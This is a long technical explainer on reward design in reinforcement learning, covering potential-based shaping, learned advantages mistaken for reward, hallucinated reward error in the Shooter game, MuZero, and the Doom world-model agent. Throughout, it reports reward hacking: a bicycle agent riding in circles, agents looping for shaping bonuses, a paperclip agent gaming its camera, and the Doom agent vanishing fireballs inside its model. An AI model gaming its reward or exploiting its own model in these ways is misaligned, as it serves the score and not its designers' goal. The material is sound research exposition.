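Each step's positive term cancels the next step's negative one, and the last remaining term shrinks to zero as the run goes on. (If the run can end, the potential of the end state must be zero.) The total depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's value from a given state changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The calculation doesn't use transition probabilities, so the result holds in any environment with the same states. Klassen (2016) adds in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

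In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a bicycle agent rode in circles because its extra rewards didn't cancel over a lap. It earned reward for driving towards the goal, but at first had no penalty for driving away, so it gained reward on one half of each lap and lost nothing on the other. The circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres and went around the starting point, though some retellings place them around the goal.

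Klassen's slides simplify this to a row of states with a goal at the end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, each ordinary move gives −1, and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal raises the reward for a forward move to 2, while a move back still gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and repeating this forever earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per state toward the goal, a move back gives −4. Going forward and back then loses 2, the same as without shaping.

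Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure an extra reward will preserve the best policy unless it is potential-based. In his course slides, *Shaping*, Parr (2024) explains that for every bonus that is not potential-based, there is some environment where it changes the best policy. A bonus that was harmless in the training environment may therefore do harm in the next one.

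Small departures from the formula also matter. Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount factor and give a reward of Φ(s') − Φ(s). With γ at 0.9, the terms no longer cancel, and the agent in effect collects a tenth of a state's potential each time it enters the state or remains there. If the potential is an estimate of value, this mildly conflates reward with value.

Marklund and colleagues reject the hypothesis that conflation is just a kind of shaping. Shaping rewards a rise in value and penalizes a fall, whereas a conflated reward adds the value again at every step. If the designer of the three-state problem used value as a potential, an agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would still lose 1 per step and would gain nothing from the shaping, because its potential wouldn't change.

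### What goes wrong when the reward depends on the action

If shaping is safe in any environment, it may seem odd that the state-action rewards failed in the changed maze. The cancellation only works if the agent computes the extra reward from the next state it actually reaches. A reward model that sees only the state and the action can't do this. It has to learn an average over the next states that followed that action in training:

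$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

The old transition probabilities are now inside the reward model. Relearning the transition model doesn't remove them.

In the two-state example, let the potential be the value function, so Φ(A) is 8.59 and Φ(B) is 7.03. The formula then gives 0 in A, 0 for pressing *try* in B, and 0.9 × 7.03 − 7.03 = −0.70 for pressing *stay* in B, which are the exact advantages in the old environment. After someone swaps the buttons and the agent corrects its transition model, three reward models give the following results from B.

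| Reward model | Predicted value of always pressing *try* | Predicted value of always pressing *stay* | True value of the planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0 | 7.03 | 7.03 |
| State only, plus shaping from the actual next state | −7.03 | 0 | 7.03 |
| Old advantage of the state and action | 0 | −2.09 | 0 |

All three reward definitions lead to the same policy in the old environment. In the new one, the shaped reward lowers both predicted values by 7.03, which leaves their order unchanged. The old advantage still penalises the button that used to be wrong, so the planner never presses it.

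Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* for a set of environments if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward in each of them. Their main theorem gives conditions under which training in one environment is enough to learn such a reward. The true and learned rewards must both depend only on the state, and the learned reward must explain the expert's behaviour in training. All states in the training environment must also be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

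The proof starts from the fact that two rewards explaining the same behaviour can differ only by a shaping term. A state-only reward doesn't depend on the action, so the average potential after each action must be the same. If each action leads to only one state, all the states the agent can reach in one step from a given state must therefore have equal potential. Because the links connect all the states, every state has the same potential. The shaping term is then a constant, so the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant.

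When outcomes are random, the linking condition isn't enough. Suppose every action leads to every state with equal probability. All the states are linked, but no action is better than any other whatever the reward is, so the reward can't be inferred from the expert's behaviour. The training environment must also offer actions that differ in how likely they are to lead to each state.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all environments must depend only on the state. This is slightly too strong, because the second reward model in the table also depends on the next state and still works under any transition function. A reward that depends on the agent's action, however, fails under some transition functions.

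### Mistaking the advantage for the reward

Developers may also learn an advantage function unintentionally. If people choose between clips by regret, but the learning method assumes they choose by summed reward, the method learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out the consequences of using this approximation as a reward.

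If the method learns the advantage exactly, the optimal policies don't change. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so no run can total more than 0, and the agent reaches that total by always taking the best action. It can choose that action from the immediate scores alone, without planning.

A learned advantage is only approximate, and an error that adds the same constant to every score is particularly hard to avoid. When two clips have the same length, the constant changes neither the difference between their total scores nor the predicted choice, so the data can't determine it. As in the earlier example with the *quit* action, a constant can matter a great deal in tasks that end. If the agent can find a loop with a positive total score, the best-scoring policy repeats it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the run, even when it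 should carry on.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds, with simulated people who chose by regret. They compared an agent that planned with the learned function as its reward to one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total reward predicted which agent would do better, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

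So the approximation usually did little harm, and Q-learning, a standard model-free method, learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward. The researchers also reduced the problem with loops by adding clips that continue after the task has ended, where every further step is worth 0. This brought the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. They still warn developers against assuming the mistake is harmless, because it often arbitrarily biases the agent for or against finishing.

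These experiments kept each grid world the same for learning and testing. The swapped buttons show that even the exact advantage can fail when the environment changes. Fu and colleagues describe it as "heavily entangled" with the training environment, because it scores each action by what the best policy would have done there. It still works only if the best actions stay the same. If *try* still led to A but worked 30% of the time instead of 50%, the old advantage would still give the right button the highest score.

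### Demonstrations in more than one environment

The 2017 experiments tried to learn a transferable reward from one training environment by restricting what the reward could depend on. More recent work instead uses an expert's behaviour in several environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) explains in general terms why behaviour from several tasks leaves less doubt about the reward. In the swapped-button example, an expert would press *try* under the old wiring and *stay* under the new one, and no fixed bonus for pressing *try* can explain both choices.

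*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) shows which parts of a reward can't be inferred from demonstrations in a single environment, no matter how many the expert gives. These include shaping terms and the rewards of states the agent can't reach. The resulting error in the inferred reward is therefore a systematic bias. Earlier theory had shown that as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity if their transition probabilities differ enough.

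Villin and colleagues study how to choose environments for demonstrations when demonstrations are hard to obtain. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a reliable rough estimate of the reward, it repeatedly selects the environment that would reveal the most about the parts that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward from as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as the methods they compared it with.

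They also prove that the worst-case loss from using the learned reward across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. If the expert performs worse than assumed, this adds a corresponding error. In an environment outside the available set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the expert gives, because the best behavior there may depend on a part of the reward that the available environments could not reveal.

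Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a more accurate model of how people behave gives a more accurate reward. They don't offer a similar guarantee for the agent's performance, because some environments, such as the three-state problem, amplify small errors in the reward, and the designer may not know which environment comes next.

### Rewards over observations, internal states and the world

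All of this assumes that the reward model can access the state of the environment, as it can in a simulator. A robot in a warehouse has only its observations and its own estimate of that state, so the designer has to decide which of the two the reward should depend on.

Suppose a designer wants an agent to make as many paperclips as possible, a common thought experiment in AI safety. The reward could depend on observations, giving one point for each paperclip in view. An agent with this reward loses points when it looks away from its pile, so it may stare at the pile instead of making more. A wider camera raises the score without adding any paperclips, and switching a camera off for repairs lowers it. The designer also has to specify in advance what success will look like through the agent's sensors, which is hard if no one has seen that outcome before.

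The reward could instead depend on the agent's internal state, such as its running estimate of how many paperclips exist. The agent can then look away without losing reward, because the estimate includes paperclips that are out of sight. But the designer has to find that estimate among the agent's internal variables and know how to read it. If the agent keeps learning, those variables may come to represent something else, but a fixed reward function will still compute the reward as if their meaning hadn't changed. This can happen even if the environment stays the same.

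A reward over environment states would count the paperclips themselves, as the designer intends, and would still work after a change of camera or internal representation. In chess, a programmer can write such a reward directly because the program knows the exact position and the rules define a win. In most other settings, the agent can only estimate the state, so the designer has to define the reward over observations or internal states instead. A learned reward model can be retrained when sensors or representations change, if someone supplies new examples with reliable labels.

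### An unbiased definition of reward

These cases suggest calling a reward definition *unbiased* if its ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the training environment, the training policy or the designer's beliefs about how to achieve those outcomes. This is a working definition, not a standard one.

The old advantage function fails because it depends on the training environment, and the count of paperclips in view fails for the same reason if the cameras change. The classifier in GAIL, the method that produced the copied policy in the maze and ant tests, fails because it depends on the training policy. It only learns to tell the agent's current behaviour from the expert's. Fu and colleagues point out that once the agent matches the expert, the classifier gives every state and action a score of 0.5, which is useless as a reward.

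The bicycle bonus fails because it relies on the belief that the agent will reach the goal by driving towards it. Potential-based shaping can encode the same belief and still work, because the bonuses that encode it cancel out of the total reward.

A belief about means can also enter a reward model when a system infers rewards from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who underestimates how long a paper will take and ends up writing late into the night. A system that assumes the student cares too much about the short term might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. The designer's mistaken belief about how the student plans leads to a false goal in the reward model.

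An unbiased reward definition can still be wrong. For example, a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A ranks outcomes the same way in every environment, but that ranking is the opposite of what the designer wants.

A good argument against rewarding only ends is that agents may learn very slowly. Parr gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the dog to complete the whole task may never get to give a reward, so trainers start by rewarding the dog for going into the closet. An agent exploring at random may likewise never reach the end that earns the reward.

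Potential-based shaping can provide this help without changing the goal. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with better initial value estimates. If the potential equals the true value function, a planner that updates its value estimates in repeated passes needs only one pass. A poor potential can slow learning, but as Parr notes, it doesn't change the best policy.

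Shaping also helps planners that can't look far ahead. In the original two-state example, a planner that considers only the immediate reward can't choose between *try* and *stay* in B, because both score 0. With the value function as a potential, *try* scores 0 on average and *stay* scores −0.70, so the planner correctly chooses *try*.

However, the guarantee covers only the best policy over the whole run, and a limited planner may not find it. In the altered maze, a potential learned from the old maze would still rise along the left-hand route. A planner that searches all the way to the target would still take the right-hand route, but one that looks only a single step ahead would follow the potential to the blocked passage and stay there.

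## The Shooter game: a correct reward function that fails with a flawed transition model

In planning, the reward model scores the states that the transition model predicts. Keeping a reward model while relearning the transition model treats the two as separate despite this connection. A flawed transition model can predict states that cannot occur in the real environment, and a reward function that is correct for every real state can be badly wrong about these imagined ones. The standard analysis of planning errors does not address this problem, because it counts the two models' errors separately.

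### The standard accounting

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far a policy's predicted return can be from its actual return, given the largest error each model makes in a single step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for a run of $H$ steps without discounting, with rewards between 0 and 1:

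$$|\hat V - V| \le \varepsilon_R H + \varepsilon_T \frac{H(H-1)}{4}$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in any state's reward, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the largest total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state. If the model moves 1% of the probability to the wrong state, one probability is 0.01 too low and another 0.01 too high, so $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.02.

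The total reward error grows in proportion to the horizon because each step adds one error. A transition error also affects every later step. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at the first of ten steps, the reward for that 1% can be wrong in each of the nine steps that follow. The same error at the second step affects the eight steps after it, and so on down to none at the last step. The total is 1% of 45 steps, or 0.45 steps' worth of wrong reward. With twenty steps it is 1% of 190, or 1.9, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the error.

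The table uses a reward error of 0.01 and a transition model that misplaces 1% of the probability.

| Steps | Reward part | Transition part | Sum | Lobel and Parr's tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4,995 | 5,005 | 901 |

A run of 1,000 steps can't return more than 1,000, so a limit of 5,005 is useless. The lemma overcounts because it adds an error of 1% of the total probability at every step, including the part the model has already misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of the probability that is still in the right place, which is at least 99% after one step, at least 99% of that after two, and so on.

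Their limit can't be improved without further assumptions, because some models reach it. Suppose an agent actually stays forever in a state with a reward of 1, but the reward model predicts a reward of 0.99 and the transition model predicts a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a worthless state. The error is then exactly the figure in the last column. The error therefore grows roughly quadratically only while the accumulated error is small.

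These limits apply to a single policy. A planner that picks the best policy under its models can lose up to twice as much, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the one it should have picked.

A small transition error in one state can also cause a larger one in the next. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) analyses this for environments made up of connected agents, tools and tasks. In its bound on a planner's loss, the reward term is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the reward error, but the transition term grows exponentially with the horizon if errors multiply faster than discounting shrinks them.

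### Dividing a data budget

If the two errors simply add up, a developer can work out which one is cheaper to reduce. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, consider a fixed budget for two kinds of data: observed transitions, and reward labels, which often cost more because a person has to supply them. Their starting point is a version of the accounting for environments with continuous states and no randomness:

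$$|\hat J - J| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + m\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad m = \frac{\gamma k L_r}{1-\gamma k L_f}, \qquad k = 1+L_\pi$$

$J$ is the policy's return, and the two ε's are the worst one-step errors of the reward model and the transition model. The factor $m$ weights the transition error relative to the reward error. The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ measure sensitivity. $L_f$ limits how far apart two similar states can be after one step, relative to how far apart they started. $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ similarly limit how much the reward and the policy's action can differ.

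If γ is 0.9, $L_r$ is 1 and the policy ignores the state, so that $L_\pi$ is 0, the reward error has a weight of 10. If $L_f$ is 1, so that differences between states persist, the transition error has a weight of 90. If $L_f$ is 0.5, the differences halve at each step and the weight falls to about 16. The bound holds only when $\gamma k L_f$ is below 1, so it does not cover the runaway errors in Song and Cai's analysis.

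Timor and colleagues then assume that each error shrinks as a power of the number of samples, $N^{-\alpha}$ for transitions and $N^{-\beta}$ for rewards. Minimising the bound under a fixed budget gives an allocation rule, which simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{spending on transitions}}{\text{spending on reward labels}} = \frac{\alpha \times \text{transition part of the bound}}{\beta \times \text{reward part of the bound}}$$

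More money should go to the model that contributes more to the error, but also to the one that improves faster with data.

The researchers estimated the exponents in an artificial environment they built from fixed, randomly initialised neural networks, with 12 numbers describing each state. They trained transition and reward models on between 2,000 and 200,000 samples, with 100 runs at each size. The exponents were 0.11 for the transition model and 0.96 for the reward model. Halving the reward error therefore takes about twice as much data, while halving the transition error takes over 500 times as much.

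With these exponents, splitting the budget equally between transitions and reward labels is right only when the transition part of the bound is about nine times the reward part. Because the reward error falls so quickly, the share spent on transitions should grow as the budget grows. Under the rule, the number of reward labels increases only about 3.7 times for every tenfold increase in transitions.

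The gap between the exponents does not occur in every problem. Both were close to 1 in a set of simple linear control problems that the researchers used for another test. The difference in size between a reward, which is one number, and a state, which here consists of twelve, may explain much of the gap.

The bound held in all 525 configurations the researchers tried, but it was typically about 65 times the real error. The allocation rule was also hard to apply. With worst-case sensitivity constants, it overstated the best ratio of transitions to reward labels by a factor of about 2,000. When the researchers instead measured how strongly the return responded to each model's actual errors, the typical prediction for nonlinear problems was within about 6%. They warn that these measurements may be impractical for large systems.

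More reward labels help only with random errors, like the noisy readings in the earlier example. Timor and colleagues prove a similar result for REINFORCE, a standard method that improves a policy by using sampled runs to estimate which small change would raise its return. More runs reduce the effect of noise on that estimate, but not of systematic bias.

The proof compares the learned reward with the true reward in each state of the imagined run, so it assumes that the true reward is defined in every state the models can generate. It also assumes that similar states have similar rewards. Neither assumption is safe when the states are pictures and a few wrong pixels can turn a valuable picture into one that no player has ever seen.

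### The game and the garbled explosion

Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, uses a simple video game called Shooter to demonstrate the problem. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets upwards at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 points for hitting a target, or 20 for hitting the bullseye in the middle. The target then explodes, and the shape of the explosion shows how many points the hit earned.

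The transition model predicts each pixel of the next screen separately, using a window of the current screen around that pixel, seven pixels wide and five high. The window extends only two rows below the pixel, so for some parts of the target it doesn't include the arriving bullet. The model therefore predicts only part of the explosion correctly. More training can't fix this, because the necessary information is outside the window.

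Someone who knows the rules would probably write a reward function that checks the three target positions for explosions, awards 10 or 20 points if it finds one, and subtracts 1 for a shot. This function is correct on every screen the real game can produce, but on the imagined screen it finds no proper explosion and awards nothing.

Suppose the explosion comes five steps after the shot and the discount factor is 0.9. A shot that hits the bullseye is then worth 20 × 0.59 − 1, or about 10.8 points, at the moment of firing. With the flawed transition model and the correct reward function, the predicted value of the same shot is −1, so the planner has no reason to fire.

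The real game never shows the garbled screen, so reward data from the game can't determine what value it should have. A reward function could assign it any value and still be correct on every real screen. For planning with this particular model, the most useful value is 20, because the model predicts the garbled screen after a bullseye.

### Hallucinated reward error

Talvitie replaces the standard accounting with a measure that covers imagined states. Start the real game and the transition model from the same state and apply the same actions to both. After $t$ steps the game is in some state $s_t$ and the model in some state $z_t$, which may be different. *Hallucinated reward error* is the gap between the reward the game gives in its state and the reward the reward model gives in the transition model's state. Theorem 5 states that the average error in predicted return over $T$ steps is at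 most the discounted sum of these gaps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|$$

The formula has no separate term for transition error. A transition model can predict the wrong screen at every step without adding to the total, as long as the reward model gives each wrong screen the correct screen's reward.

This limit is never looser than the corresponding version of the standard one (Theorem 6). Both limits include the reward model's ordinary error where the imagined and real states match. Where the states differ, the standard limit adds at least the full range of possible rewards, as if the error were as large as possible, while Talvitie's adds only the actual difference between the predicted and real rewards.

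Rewards in Shooter range from −1 to 20, so the standard method assigns an error of at least 21 to the garbled screen after a bullseye, whatever reward the reward model predicts for it. The method therefore gives no reason to prefer one reward model over another. Hallucinated reward error is 20 for the correct reward function, even though that function makes no errors on real screens, and 0 for a reward model that scores the garbled screen at 20.

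The measure also bounds how much return the resulting plan can lose. For the simple planner in these experiments, the loss is at most 4/(1 − γ) times the error in predicted return, plus a term for the planner's weaknesses. The multiplier is 40 when γ is 0.9, so small errors can still lead to large losses.

### Training the reward model on imagined states

To reduce hallucinated reward error, Talvitie extended an earlier algorithm called Hallucinated DAgger-MC, which had taken the reward function as given. Each round of the extended version works as follows:

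1. Choose a real state and an action. Half of these come from the agent's current plan. Most of the others come from a separate source meant to cover the situations a good player would meet.
2. Start the real game and the transition model from that state.
3. Choose further actions at random and apply the same ones to both.
4. At each step, store the model's state and the action with the reward from the real game. A garbled explosion that coincides with a real bullseye gets the label 20.
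5. Store the model's state and the action with the real game's next state as well. From these examples the transition model learns to get back on course after a mistake.
6. Update both models, make a new plan and begin the next round.

Ordinary reward learning differs only at the fourth step, where it stores the real state with the real reward. The reward model's training data therefore contains no garbled explosions.

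This procedure requires the developer to restart the environment from chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot.

### Results in three versions of the game

At every move, the planner tried each action in 50 imagined runs of 20 steps, choosing all later actions at random, and took the action with the highest average return, using a discount factor of 0.9. Each round of training used 500 parallel runs, after which Talvitie tested the new plan in a game of 30 steps. The results are averages over 50 independent trials.

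Talvitie compared three reward functions: the correct one, one learned from real screens, and one learned from imagined screens. The learned functions added up scores for small patches of the screen, a form that could represent the correct function exactly. Talvitie paired each function with two kinds of transition model, one trained only on real screens and one trained to recover from its own mistakes.

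The first version of the game gave the transition model a seven-by-seven-pixel window, large enough to predict every pixel correctly. A transition model trained on real screens did about as well as a perfect one. Training it on its own mistakes added noise and made the plans slightly worse with the correct reward function. Learning the reward from imagined screens made up for the loss.

In the second version, the bullseyes moved from side to side. A single screen doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the transition model couldn't predict where it would be next. When the transition model had trained only on real screens, its mistakes about the bullseyes spread through the rest of the picture and planning failed badly. Even then, learning the reward from imagined screens helped enough to beat random play.

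The third version brought back the fixed bullseyes and used the seven-by-five-pixel window that garbles explosions. The table gives the results for transition models trained to recover from their own mistakes.

| Version of the game | Correct reward function | Reward learned from real screens | Reward learned from imagined screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large window | Slightly worse than with ordinary transition training | Better than the correct function | About as good as with ordinary transition training |
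| Moving bullseyes | Worst of the three | Better than the correct function | Best of the three |
| Small window | Fails | Poor | About as good as planning with a perfect model |

The small window gives the clearest result. The transition model's rollouts were stable but could not generate the explosion, and a planner with the correct reward function failed. Changing only the reward model brought performance close to that of a planner with a perfect model.

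A reward model trained on real screens also beat the correct function. The correct function gives points only for a complete explosion, while a sum of patch scores can probably give some points for a partly correct one. Talvitie calls this benefit a coincidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach the reward model how to score imagined screens. The benefit wasn't enough with the small window.

The experiments cover one small game, and the set-up was favourable. The extra training states came from following the optimal policy, which a developer facing a new problem wouldn't have. Talvitie also chose the best of five learning rates for each method. These choices could affect the size of the benefit in other problems, but they don't explain why the correct reward function failed, since it needed no training.

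### A better plan and a worse definition of the goal

A reward model that gives 20 points for a garbled explosion is useful only with a transition model that garbles explosions in that way. If a developer widens the window and the new transition model draws explosions correctly, the old reward model may give them the wrong reward, because only the starting screen of each training run was certain to be real. If a new level of the game includes worthless damaged targets that look like the garbled explosion, the reward model would give 20 points for them, and the planner would choose actions to keep one on the screen.

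This conflicts with what a robot in a changed environment needs, which is a reward that describes the goal independently of how the agent predicts the world. The correct reward function for Shooter does this, but the agent plans badly when it uses that function with the flawed model. It plans well with the fitted function, which depends on the model's predictions. Talvitie notes a related argument made by Sorg and colleagues in 2010, that when an agent's model or planner is limited, a reward function other than the true one can lead to better behaviour.

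A developer can use a fitted reward model and still keep the definition of the goal outside it, because in Talvitie's procedure the real game supplies the rewards. If the transition model changes, the developer can discard the fitted reward model and train another from the same source. This requires that the environment still be available for parallel runs and that something can still supply correct rewards. If people supply the rewards, the developer may have to pay for new labels after every change to the transition model.

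The method can't correct a bias in the rewards it copies. If a faulty sensor in the two-state example reads 1.2 whenever the agent is in B, parallel runs attach that reading to whatever state the transition model predicts at the same step. Hallucinated reward error, measured against the sensor's readings, can then be zero even though the planner still chooses to stay in B forever.

The theorems also require a deterministic environment. In the original two-state example, pressing *try* in B leads to A half the time. Even a perfect transition model, run in parallel with the environment, would make its own random draw. Whichever state it samples after that step, the real agent is in A only half the time, so the average label is 0.5 for both states and no longer distinguishes the good state from the worthless one.

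The imagined runs must also follow a *blind* policy, which chooses actions without using the current state. Otherwise the game and the model could receive different actions once their states differed, and comparing their rewards would make little sense. Talvitie argues that neither condition is as restrictive as it seems. Planners of this kind most often choose actions at random in their imagined runs, and a random policy is blind. Many environments that look random, such as Atari games, are deterministic but too complicated for the model to capture.

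Finally, the procedure trains the transition model to predict states and then fits the reward model to the result, rather than searching for the best pair of models. A transition model that predicts states less accurately might allow better reward predictions.

### Models trained only to predict reward and value

Theorem 5 has no term for transition error, so one could train both models together to predict rewards accurately, without training the transition model to predict real states. Talvitie considers the theorem support for this approach, but warns that sequences of rewards may be much harder to learn from than sequences of states, especially when rewards are rare.

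The best-known system of this type is MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2020. It matched the superhuman play of an earlier system, AlphaZero, in Go, chess and shogi without being given a model of the rules to search with. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes its three networks. The first turns the current observation into a list of numbers called a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. The third predicts the value of a latent state and the probability of each action there.

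During training, MuZero runs its model for a few steps alongside a recorded game and adjusts all three networks so that their predictions match the recorded rewards, an estimate of the value, and the actions its search favoured. It doesn't compare the predicted latent state with the next real observation. The standard accounting can't be applied in the usual way because the model makes no separate prediction of the next real state to check.

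The theory behind such models is *value equivalence*. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if it gives the same results as the real environment when the agent uses it to update those values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a variant of MuZero's training objective as based on this theory. A value-equivalent model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the chosen policies and values, so it can be much simpler than a full model of the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that adding policies and value functions leaves fewer models that qualify, until only the true transition model remains.

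This limits what an agent can reuse. A new goal has different value functions, and the model may have left out what matters for them. The reward function can't be reused across training runs either, because it scores latent states, whose meaning depends on the run. One run might represent A by 0 and B by 1, and another the reverse. A reward function from one run would then rank the two states backwards in the other, and the planner would stay in B.

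Jinke He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model evaluates policies in three deterministic tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 agents per task. The model predicted returns accurately over very short horizons, but its errors grew with the horizon, even for the policy that had gathered its training data. The errors were larger for action sequences that this policy rarely chose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate value estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

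To test how much the model could contribute to planning, the researchers replaced MuZero's value estimates in the search with random imagined runs. They then removed the search's usual preference for actions that are more likely under the learned policy. With the true model, this search worked. With MuZero's model, it did much worse in the pole task and failed completely in the other two.

Restoring the preference helped, partly because it kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. Planning then improved on the learned policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though much less than planning with the true model. In Breakout it brought no improvement. MuZero's success is therefore weak evidence that its model would support a planner looking for new behaviour. These tests don't cover later systems that add other training objectives, such as predicting the representation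 of the next observation.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a model's predictions are random, training objectives like MuZero's can give a wrong model a smaller penalty than a perfect one, even with unlimited data. In the two-state example, suppose training penalises the squared difference between the value of one predicted next state and the value of the actual next state. The true probability of staying in A is 0.9. A perfect model draws its prediction at random with the same probabilities, so its prediction differs from the actual state 18% of the time. A model that always predicts A is wrong only 10% of the time, so it gets the smaller penalty. A planner using that model would value A at 10 instead of 8.59.

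The original MuZero avoids this fault because its model is deterministic. From A, a deterministic latent model could predict a state that corresponds to neither A nor B and give it their average value, 8.43. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, some deterministic model correctly predicts the average value one step ahead even in a random environment. For random models, they draw several predictions and subtract an estimate of the variance from the penalty. This removes the bias in learning the model, but the agent still needs a separate, standard method to learn the value of each state.

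In small random test problems, the corrected objective usually gave the most accurate values, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. The correction clearly improved a MuZero-style agent on simulated humanoid robots but made less difference on simulated dogs. Random models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator has no randomness. Voelcker and colleagues cite earlier findings that random predictions make it harder for an agent to exploit its model's errors.

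## The Doom agent: plans that succeed only inside the transition model

In the Shooter game, a flawed transition model kept the planner from finding a good move. A transition model can also make bad behaviour look good, and a planner that searches widely is likely to find that behaviour. This is called model exploitation. The best-known case comes from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of one level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses this case to show how an agent can win the model's version of a game instead of the real one.

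### Training inside the model

In the level, monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stand still. It earns a reward of 1 for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. An agent solves the level if it survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 runs.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 runs of an agent that acted at random. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network, the transition model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the action and a memory of earlier steps. It also predicted whether the agent would die. An agent could then play in an imitation of the level, produced by feeding the transition model its own predictions.

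A simple controller with 1,088 parameters chose the actions. An evolutionary search tested 64 controllers at a time, each in 16 imagined runs, and generated new controllers from the results. Ha and Schmidhuber state in the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), that they never trained the agent in the real game.

The agent earns one point for each step it survives, so there is almost no room for error in the reward. Because the transition model determines when the imagined agent dies, any false success comes from errors in that model.

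In early experiments, the search found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some imagined runs. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could read the transition model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing inside the game engine, and this made it easier to find movements that manipulated the model. The recordings also came from a random player, which survives only about 210 steps on average, so the model had learned from few examples of a player who lasts much longer.

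### Scores at five temperatures

The transition model outputs a probability distribution over the next state and samples from it. The temperature, τ, controls how random the sample is. At a low temperature, the sample is nearly always the most likely outcome. At temperatures above 1, unlikely outcomes come up more often than the model's learned probabilities imply. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

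| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

For comparison, the best score on the public leaderboard was 820. The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures played almost perfectly in the model but no better than a random player in the real game.

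At a temperature of 0.1, however, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does, presumably because firing is rarely the most likely next event and a nearly deterministic draw never selects it. The agent survives almost however it behaves, so it has nothing to learn. Extinguishing fireballs, by contrast, is a trick the agent has to discover, because it takes particular movements to make the model go wrong.

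Noise makes those movements less reliable. They work by steering the model's memory into states where fireballs don't form, and random draws keep pushing it out of those states. The trick then works in only some imagined runs, so its average score drops. Dodging loses less because it works wherever the fireballs go, and the search begins to favour it. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined level was harder than the real one. Fireballs swerved unpredictably and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason, so it survived longer in the real game than in the model.

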